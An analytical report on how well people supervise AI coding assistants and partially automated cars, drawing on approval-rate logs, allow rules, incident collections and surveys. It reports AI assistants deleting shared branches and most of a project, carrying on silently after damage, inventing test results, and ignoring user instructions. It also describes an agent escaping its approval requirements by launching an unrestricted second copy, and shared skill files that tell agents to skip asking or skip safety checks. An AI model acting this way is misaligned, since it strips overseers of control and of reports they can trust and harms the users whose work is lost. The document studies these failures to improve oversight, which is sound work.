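The assistant's actions in that time matter more. Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, nearly half of them in software engineering. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but a complex task can take hundreds of actions, and at that rate a task with 200 would include one or two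 irreversible ones.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with its earlier figure of 93%. It argued that such a high rate suggests many people approve them by reflex.

Whether it does depends on how many of the prompts deserved a refusal. Call that share *q*. Users refuse 3% of prompts altogether, so even if every refusal hits a bad command, the share of bad commands they stop is at most

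3% / q

If 10% of commands are bad, the approval rate alone is enough to show that users miss at least 70% of the bad ones. If 3% or fewer are bad, a reviewer who caught every bad command could have the same approval rate.

A rough value for *q* comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which refused seven, or about 1% of those it reviewed. The table uses that rate, so ten of its 1,000 prompts deserve refusal.

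| User | Bad commands refused (of 10) | Harmless commands refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, and also turns down 20 harmless commands she doesn't want | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Approval rates don't distinguish the first two users, although one stops every bad command and the other stops almost none. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which assesses each request with no lapses from boredom, approved 99% of them, more than Claude Code's users do.

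The 1% is only a rough guide to *q*, because the reviewer can misjudge commands. On artificial test cases, it let through about one in ten actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *q* may be even lower for Claude Code in Manual mode, which asks about many routine actions, whereas Codex's sandbox filters most of them out first.

An average approval rate of 97% can also combine two very different groups of users. If three quarters of prompts go to people who approve everything, the others must be refusing 12% of theirs.

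Even the rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. It could mean that users read less or that the assistant proposes fewer bad commands. Changes in which users see prompts, and for which commands, also affect the rate. Suppose 90 of a developer's 100 prompts are for running tests. She approves all of those and refuses three of the other ten, so her approval rate is 97%. Once she writes an allow rule for the tests, she sees only the other ten prompts, and her approval rate drops to 70% although she is as careful as before. Allow rules should therefore have lowered the overall rate as they spread, but it rose.

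Anthropic's best evidence that prompts get little attention is a comparison with the plans Claude Code can show users before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they evidently do say no when they have an opinion about a proposal. But even someone who read both with equal care would reject more plans than prompts, because plans raise questions of taste and design. A developer may reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature.

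An experimenter can measure how many bad commands people catch only if they know in advance which commands are bad. Anthropic met this condition by planting a bad command in a test with 1,053 people.

### Allow rules and bypass mode

Settings show more directly what users have stopped checking. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

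Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs any program it is given, and a Python program can delete a folder or send a file to an outside server. Someone who allows every `python` command has approved nearly anything the assistant might write, even if she only meant to stop the prompts about one script. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if the percentages are of all active users, but only about half did if they are of those with a rule.

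These developers are nominally still in Manual mode. They see prompts for some commands and may read them carefully, but the commands that could do the most damage run without a prompt. Anthropic thinks many people wrote the rules that allow this because they were convenient. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules so that its reviewer can check the commands they would have let through.

The August announcement also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This sounds worse than it is, because the figure includes both people who once allowed `npm test` and people who have removed nearly every prompt.

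The announcement also reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. This figure is harder to dismiss, but it counts sessions rather than people. If a tenth of users always chose bypass mode and each started three times as many sessions as other users, they alone would produce the 25%. The figure also includes sessions from people who run the assistant in an isolated container, as Anthropic advises, and who therefore risk much less.

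Codex users have set up similar shortcuts. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who allow every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its restrictions off, so the first copy could avoid its approval requirements by launching the second. OpenAI doesn't report what percentage of users have such broad rules, and its staff may be unusually confident users.

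The evidence on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, is more about which settings it offers than how many people use them. Its "Run Everything" mode runs every action automatically. A thread on Cursor's support forum, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, shows why even good usage figures could mislead. A user complained that the editor kept switching to Auto-review, Cursor's automated reviewer. The reply explained that the approval card had an "Enable Auto-review" box, ticked by default, so anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed the mode for later commands too. A count of Cursor's settings would record this user as having chosen Auto-review, even though they had been trying to avoid it.

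One version of GitHub's Copilot works in the cloud and returns its changes for a developer to accept. *AgentLogs* collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular projects, nearly all of them from this version. Because the assistant works on a remote machine, people check its work mainly by reviewing the finished changes, so approval rates for individual commands would be a poor measure of how well they supervise it.

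### A comparison by the company selling the alternative

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in sessions with and without human approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

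This suggests that people approve some very damaging commands. It doesn't show that auto mode is safer, because the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Comparing the modes requires knowing the share of sessions flagged in each and accounting for differences in the kinds of work people do in them.

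Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Its competitors had a similar reason. OpenAI complained about approval fatigue when it released its own automated reviewer, and Cursor wrote in the week it launched Auto-review that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. They may all be right, since each can see its users' behavior and probably wouldn't build an automated reviewer if it thought the prompts were working. But most of the figures on approvals and settings come from one company, and outsiders can't recalculate them. Simon Willison, an independent developer, said he would like "more independent confirmation" of another result in Anthropic's announcement, on attempts to hijack the assistant.

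### What 290 reports of damaged files contain

Incident reports come from users and security researchers, so they depend less on the assistants' makers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", users' name for running an assistant without approval prompts. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Google's Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. The paper classes 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm.

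They then assigned each report one or more causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, for example when it deleted files it was supposed to rename. The software around the model, which enforces the permissions, was a cause in 218, and the user's review was a cause in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. These two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

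The 31 reports describe prompts that are hard to check even when the user is paying attention. Approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a chain of commands that checked the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the result. The user could approve that chain and also tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite other files as well. A prompt like this lowers the chance that a check catches an error (*d* in the earlier inequality), however long the user spends on it, so she also has less reason to read the next one.

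Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Their reports fit that explanation, but 80 cases of auto-approval don't establish that it causes more damage, because the comparison depends on how common auto-approval is in ordinary sessions. Auto-approval contributed to 28% of the reports. Using the formula for inattentive drivers, if 25% of ordinary sessions are auto-approved, an auto-approved session is about 14% more likely to lead to a report than any other. If the share is 40%, the figure for Anthropic's most experienced users, it is about 43% less likely. The products and periods behind these figures don't match well enough to tell which share applies. People may also be more willing to auto-approve when they have backups, and less willing to post about a disaster they feel they caused.

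Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in the collection, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, where version control usually offers no protection. Among cases with a known outcome, the damage was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. People are more likely to report losses they can't repair, so permanent damage is probably less common among all mistakes.

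The assistant usually did not warn users. In 68% of cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users whose awareness was known noticed at once, but about 10% found out later and 8% never did. Someone who relies on the assistant's summary instead of looking at the files could easily notice late or not at all.

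The researchers' remedy is to have the user check changes after a command has run. They built a file system that keeps the assistant's changes separate until the user accepts them, and requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the assistant noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user still has to read a list of what changed, but she no longer has to predict the effects of a command.

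### How a request to tidy up deletes shared work

One of the clearest accounts of a loss comes from Anthropic, which adapted it from its internal incident log. It concerns branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. A developer usually has some branches on her own computer, while those in the team's shared copy belong to everyone.

The user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches". The assistant first listed the branches in the shared copy, which changes nothing. It then wrote a pattern to match the ones that seemed old and issued a command to delete every match.

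The user hadn't mentioned the shared copy and may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Each step follows from the one before, so the mistake is easy to miss until the last command. Even then, the user would have to work out which branches the command's pattern matched and whether a colleague still needed any of them. That takes much longer than reading a line of text, and if the user doesn't check, the colleague bears much of the loss. Anyone who still had a copy of a deleted branch could restore it, but work that existed only in the shared copy might be gone.

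In a Cursor case collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user switched off delete protection so that the assistant could remove duplicate files. The assistant later deleted 90% of the project. Allow rules carry the same risk because they stay in effect after the task that prompted them.

In a third case, even a user who read the command might have approved it. The assistant was trying to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. To catch the error, the user would have had to know this convention and notice the missing quotation marks.

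### Shared instructions not to ask

In all these cases the users either approved the action or had chosen the settings that allowed it. Sometimes, though, an instruction to skip a check comes from a stranger, in a "skill", which is a file of reusable instructions that an assistant loads for a particular task, such as publishing a new release. Developers share these files widely, and a person can install one without reading every line.

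Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analyzed 1.53 million English-language skills from public projects. They found that about 88,000, or one in seventeen, contained at least one instruction that loosens oversight, for example by having the agent proceed without asking the user or skip a safety check. In the sample they labeled by hand, 70.1% of these instructions applied unconditionally. The rest applied only in certain situations, such as automated tests.

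Instructions that tighten oversight appeared in 16.9% of skills, compared with 5.8% for instructions that loosen it. But the loosening instructions were more common in skills that could do more damage. Among skills with equal amounts of text about oversight, those that ran shell code, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, and were no more likely to contain a tightening one. Skills that change a project's version history were an exception, with about twice the odds of containing a tightening instruction.

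Some of the loosening is fairly mild. About a third consists of flags such as `--yes`, which answer another program's prompts in advance. If a skill instructs Claude Code to install a package with such a flag, the installer skips its confirmation prompt, but in Manual mode Claude Code still shows its own permission prompt unless an allow rule covers the command. Another 16% consists of instructions to keep going, some of which mean only that the assistant shouldn't stop at the first failed test.

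Other instructions remove a check that nothing else enforces. An assistant may normally describe its plan and wait for an answer only because it has been instructed to, and a skill can override that instruction. For a user in bypass mode, that pause may have been the last point at which the assistant would have stopped. The user has not decided to supervise less closely and may not know that the assistant would otherwise have asked.

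Sanko and Tian's count is probably too low. Their search phrases picked up an estimated 32% of loosening instructions, though that estimate is very uncertain, and their automated classifier then caught 61% of the ones it examined. They also studied only the contents of skills and did not test whether assistants follow them. In 38 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction from the user, so assistants may also ignore a skill's instruction to "always ask first".

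Few of these instructions come from developers loosening a skill for their own use. About 93% of edited copies kept the original skill's oversight instructions unchanged. Sanko and Tian found that 960 of 86,048 distinct lines made up half of all the loosening instructions across every copy. A small number of skill authors therefore decide for many users when the assistant will check with them.

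## What drivers and developers say they do

Cameras and logs record what people did but seldom why. To learn whether a driver misunderstood the system or knowingly ignored its rules, researchers have to ask. But people forget, they make their conduct sound better than it was, and those who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who don't.

### Comfortable treating the car as self-driving

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, roughly 200 for each. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, while Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

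With groups of that size, the true gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. The gap between those two and ProPILOT Assist is much too large to be chance, but the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Both groups were mostly men, whereas ProPILOT Assist owners included about as many women as men.

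Users of all three systems said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things with the automation on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that activities they considered unsafe in ordinary driving were safe with the system on. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, took the answers as a sign that early adopters still have a poor understanding of the technology's limits. The institute thought marketing had probably contributed, including commercials that show Super Cruise drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

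That may be right, but a driver could say yes to the question about self-driving either because he thinks the car can drive itself or because he knows it can't and has decided that the risk is small. Many respondents said they had once had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Those drivers had seen the automation's limits, so not knowing about them is a poor explanation for what they did afterward.

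About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said they had been locked out at some point, meaning the system switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout, so the true share is lower. But four of the 14 drivers in Mueller and colleagues' Tesla trial were locked out within a month, so a share not far below 40% is plausible for people who had owned their cars longer. Many ProPILOT Assist users had never received an attention reminder, so strict reminders are unlikely to explain why so few of them treated the car as self-driving.

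Most drivers who had received reminders called them helpful. A slim majority of the owners who reported lockouts found them irritating, but after IIHS explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. Drivers can approve of a safety feature in a survey without using it as intended, though. Those in the Tesla trial learned to end a reminder by nudging the wheel, and any of them could still have called the reminders helpful.

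### Wrong about the steering, but influenced by it

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a later survey that compared what owners believed about their cars with how the cars worked. Alexandra Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of systems from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. When the driver steers a little within the lane, the Ford and Nissan systems keep helping, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centering the car. The General Motors system resumes by itself once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, but a Tesla driver has to switch the automated steering back on.

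Mueller showed owners a video of a gentle steering maneuver and asked how their own car would respond. Most thought it would keep helping, whether or not that was true, so many General Motors and Tesla owners were wrong about a basic feature of a system they used regularly.

They then watched three highway scenes filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, the road was clear. In the other two, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose tires touched the lane line. The trailer held steady in the first of these and weaved in the second. The table compares owners of cars with cooperative steering to the other owners.

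| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Steady trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These differences are relative, so their importance depends on how many people would leave their hands off the wheel in the first place. If 30% of the other owners would leave their hands off beside a weaving trailer, about 16% of owners with cooperative steering would too. If only 5% of the other owners would, the figure for cooperative steering would be about 3%.

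The two groups held mostly the same beliefs about their cars but gave different answers about what they would do, so their beliefs probably don't explain the difference. Mueller's explanation is that drivers learn to leave the wheel alone because repeatedly switching the system back on is a nuisance. NHTSA had raised the same concern when it found that Autopilot resisted the driver's steering. Each side of the comparison includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, which rules out that difference as the cause. The comparison can't rule out differences between Ford and Tesla buyers, and participants were watching a video on a computer, so the trailer posed no danger to them.

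### Interviews with Tesla drivers

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports how 103 users described their driving with Autopilot and with an early, unfinished version of Full Self-Driving. They said they grew complacent with Autopilot over time. They let their minds wander, hung weights on the steering wheel so that they could drive hands-free, or slept. Full Self-Driving needed constant supervision. The users relaxed with the system they found dependable and watched the one they didn't, roughly as people would if their trust were justified, although they may have overestimated how dependable Autopilot was.

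Drivers who hang a weight on the steering wheel know that the car requires their hands there. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) concludes from the interviews that some users knowingly broke the rules because the checks were easy to get around, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or its limits were unclear. According to *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla emailed the early users before their first drive, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention and avoid complacency.

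Owners have since received less consistent messages, so one who knows that the manual forbids something could still reasonably doubt that Tesla means it. *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Musk had approved of some drivers texting while using the newest Full Self-Driving, but Tesla's Model Y manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, but Fortune (2025) describes Full Self-Driving as not requiring hands on the wheel.

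### Videos of people asleep

On September 9, 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation. NBC had found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted in 2026. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) says some drivers reported evading the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that the letter asked five questions, including whether the videos point to a systemic problem and what findings would lead to a recall.

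A video posted by a driver or passenger is a kind of self-report, because they choose what to film and what to say about it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes owners openly posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching TV while the car drives. In a clip covered by InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla*, the driver naps with his shoes off and his feet up by the dashboard, under a caption joking that he took the feature too seriously. The nap looks deliberate, though it could be an act. When an earlier video spread, CleanTechnica (2019) noted that nobody knew whether the driver was really asleep, and quoted an owner who argued that genuine videos would last longer than 30 seconds.

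It can also be unclear which system the car was using. Carscoops could not tell whether a woman who seemed to nod off in a Model X was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot. Police cases are better evidence on whether the driver was asleep. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Ontario police stopped a Model Y driver in Ottawa in November 2026 and charged the driver C$490 for sleeping behind the wheel. The officer reported that the driver's eyes were closed and that the driver had no hands on the wheel.

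One genuine case proves that people sleep in moving Teslas and that the monitoring doesn't always prevent it. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing what share of these naps end up in videos that journalists can find. The 43 videos would represent 4,300 naps if that share were one in 100, and 4.3 million if it were one in 100,000. The 17 videos from 2026 don't establish that sleeping is becoming more common either, because there may be more cars with the software, more people who want to film themselves, or more recent videos still online. People are also more likely to share a video of someone asleep than one of a driver glancing at a screen for a second and a half, as the driver in San Antonio did before his crash.

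Some drivers fall asleep without choosing to. In his letter, the congressman objected to a message that Teslas reportedly show to tired drivers, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". NHTSA had already told Tesla that recommending the system to people who may be unable to supervise it could encourage overreliance and imply that the car can drive safely without continuous monitoring. A drowsy driver who follows that suggestion and then falls asleep has misjudged the system, partly because of Tesla's message.

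### Approving some actions without close review

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Reading code carefully made little difference, since 61% of the developers who did so still often approved at least one type of action without close review. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

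Many developers keep a safeguard that they don't fully use. Of the 203 developers, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions and 64% said they often approved something without close review, so at least 27% said both. This may be sensible for some of them, who may read the risky requests and approve the rest without close review.

The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave the assistant in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. A rating of 4 or 5 was given by 53% of them for testing and 34% for planning. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

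If developers generally matched their supervision to the stakes, the activity should matter more than that. But the kind of activity only roughly indicates the stakes, since testing a hospital's software can matter more than planning a hobby website. Some people also give high ratings on any scale, which would inflate the share due to developers. The remaining 70.3% could include both measurement error and judgment, such as a developer trusting the assistant with tests but not with documentation.

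Anthropic's preferred explanation for its logs was that experienced users replace approval with other forms of supervision. The survey only partly supports this. Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the assistant's output and stepped in when needed. But developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that the researchers tested. They were no more likely to have safeguards such as restricted access.

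The researchers first planned to measure autonomy with five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Pilot participants found these difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to the 1-to-5 scale. A developer who plans with the assistant, approves some of its commands and ignores the rest might not know which role to pick.

The final sample of 203 came from 583 submissions. The researchers removed 251 because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes, when the pilot median was 24. They also excluded a response with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks pasted from a chatbot. This screening was necessary because the survey offered US$6 for a valid response and attracted bots. But it may also have removed some real developers who click through surveys without reading them, and who may well treat permission prompts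 the same way.

### What decides a permission

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of the factors they said would affect their decision.

| Request or circumstance | Effect on decision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Assistant runs in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
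| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trust in the tool or its maker | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible, but the prompts don't always let people apply them. A developer who checked only whether the request suited the task would have approved the command that lost colleagues' work, because deleting shared branches fits the task of cleaning up old branches. Some people who say they would "never" give an assistant access to sensitive data may have already done so through a broad allow rule that lets it read a password file without asking.

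Practitioners said they check less carefully when requests become familiar or too numerous, when the assistant runs in a sandbox, and when they are in a hurry. One recalled that the requests kept looking similar: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver work, said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result and ship it if it worked. The first remark could describe habituation or growing trust, but the second clearly describes a choice.

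How many developers say they read permission requests depends on the wording of the question. In one question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but in another only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they paid close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Some may have meant that they look at the important part, since 31.8% said they check the file named in the request and 25.2% the command or title. Another 20.6% said they approve by default. Because the answers vary so much with the wording, none of these figures reliably measures the share of developers who supervise.

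### Where answers and recordings disagree

Drivers' answers partly match the camera trials. People in the IIHS survey said they did more non-driving activities with automation on, and by the second half of the Volvo trial, cameras recorded all three groups doing the same. But most of the difference disappeared when Cooper and colleagues compared automated driving with control days, when drivers had to leave the automation off. Survey respondents may be comparing Autopilot on a quiet highway with manual driving in town, a mistake the control days were meant to prevent.

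Some owners say they pay more attention with Autopilot on. InsideEVs quotes this common remark in an article about a study of where drivers looked before and after 290 moments when they switched Autopilot off. The study found more glances away from the road with Autopilot active, and fewer glances related to driving. As InsideEVs points out, a nervous new user might really watch more closely. An experienced user may feel attentive because he is listening for alerts. In either case, drivers' own impressions are less reliable than camera recordings.

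A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with coding assistants over time, and Anthropic's logs similarly show that full auto-approve is more common with experience. But logged approval rates can't confirm or refute a user's claim to read carefully, because careful and careless readers can have the same rate.

These surveys also all leave out people who gave up on the product. IIHS sought regular users, and Wu and colleagues sought developers who currently used an assistant. Someone who found supervision exhausting and went back to driving or coding by hand would not be in either sample, so the results describe people who have adapted to the system. On the other hand, people have little reason to falsely admit that they approve commands unread or treat a Cadillac as self-driving, so the true shares among regular users may well be higher.

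### Misunderstanding or knowing choice

Users can misunderstand what the rules require, or they can misunderstand how the product works and how likely it is to fail. There is little evidence that many people misunderstand the basic rule. Tesla told its early users to pay attention, cars remind drivers to do so, and permission prompts in coding assistants are clearly requests for a decision. Where people do misunderstand the rules, it is mostly over details, such as whether Full Self-Driving requires hands on the wheel.

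Many users misunderstand how the products work. Most owners thought their car would keep helping when they steered, including many whose cars didn't. Some drivers could not tell a lockout from a brief suspension. Among Salerno and colleagues' 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what the assistant was doing and 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 people gave both answers.

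The best evidence that people knowingly choose to supervise less comes from those who described the shortcut and their reason for taking it. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Drivers who cover a camera or hang a weight on the wheel do so deliberately, to stop the car from reminding them to pay attention. Among developers who knew of incidents or worrying practices, 70% approved more actions without close review, against 43% of the others. That 70% probably also chose knowingly, although knowing about somebody else's accident is different from expecting one.

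These explanations often apply to the same person. A driver can understand a rule and deliberately break it because he badly underestimates the danger. Telling him the system's error rate might change his behavior if he believed it, but repeating the rule would not.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy, and the answers closely match the terms in the inequality for when checking is worthwhile. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, which lowers the chance of an error. Limits on what the assistant can do came up in 34% and the ability to undo its actions in 19%, and both reduce the loss from an error. All three would give developers less reason to check. A clearer view of what the assistant does and why, which 35% wanted, would instead make checking easier.

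## What controlled tests of human checking found

Experimenters can measure *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, by creating an error in front of a car on a test track or in a permission prompt and counting how many people stop it. They can't get *d* from logs, cameras or surveys, because these don't record many of the errors that people let through.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

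*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a rural test track in Sweden. Each supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After half an hour, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about 60 meters away, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car. The driver had roughly three seconds to avoid it.

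The first 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so it is unknown how many drivers would have hit the obstacle.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told them that the car had limits and that they had to supervise it continuously. Sixty had also taken a half-hour training course that covered obstacles the car would not detect. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too long. Even so, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle.

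The reminders seem to have kept drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, the 76 drivers looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the first 30. But five of the 16 drivers without the training course hit the garbage bag, including one who explained, "I trusted the car." All five were looking ahead for the entire last five seconds.

The drivers had just enough time to stop. At 70 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 56 meters. A driver who first waits one second to see whether the car will react travels another 19 meters and can no longer stop in time, but may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

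Drivers who looked away were still more likely to crash. Of the 60 trained drivers, about nine looked away at some point in the last five seconds, and six of them crashed. Of the 51 who kept looking ahead, ten crashed. If perfect monitoring had kept all 60 looking ahead, and they had crashed at the same rate as those 51, there would have been about 12 crashes instead of 16.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time when each one looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers looked surprised sooner with the dummy car than with the smaller garbage bag, but they did not steer any sooner. Those who crashed generally responded later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

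Half of the trained drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could let go. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the rule did not change how drivers responded. With groups this small, the true effect could range from 16 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to 29 more, so a hands-on rule might still help. But the rule doesn't guarantee a response, since seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before they hit the obstacle.

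Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. The drivers gave these answers afterward, when those who had hit the dummy car had a reason to say they trusted the automation. But their explanation fits the timing, because a driver who expects the car to brake won't reach for the wheel until the car obviously isn't braking.

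Experiencing a fault did not reliably correct this. Fifteen minutes before the garbage bag, the 16 drivers without the course had felt the car drift into the next lane, and six of them had done nothing. A driver who has seen the car lose its lane may still trust it to stop for an obstacle. This is an example of the lack of specificity in trust that Lee and See described.

The 28% crash rate may not carry over to ordinary roads. Researchers sat in the back seat, there was no other traffic, and some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The study also had no group that drove manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator. With automation on, drivers made their first relevant maneuver later and had less time left before a collision, but there was little sign that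 they looked at the hazards later.

### Alerts and safeguard ratings

In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested alerts in a prototype car with 25 drivers. The drivers complied substantially more when ignoring an alert had consequences. In experiments for NHTSA, the most effective ways of getting drivers to take over included a nonvisual cue. This fits with Mueller and colleagues' Tesla trial, where silent messages drew drivers' eyes to the screen.

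However, getting drivers to respond to alerts is easier than keeping them ready to act. The Tesla drivers responded to nearly every reminder but spent more time looking away as the weeks passed. To test whether an alert leaves a driver ready to act, an experimenter has to follow it with a hazard.

Since March 2024, IIHS has rated cars on the safeguards in their partial automation. Under its test protocol, a system should ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. To earn a rating of good, a car must monitor both gaze and hand position, alert an inattentive driver by sight and sound, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The driver must start or confirm every automated lane change. Cruise control must not resume by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away, and lane centering must not discourage the driver from steering.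 The automation also must not work above 80 mph, or with emergency braking or lane departure protection switched off.

The table shows how many of the 14 rated systems got each mark.

| Safeguard | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
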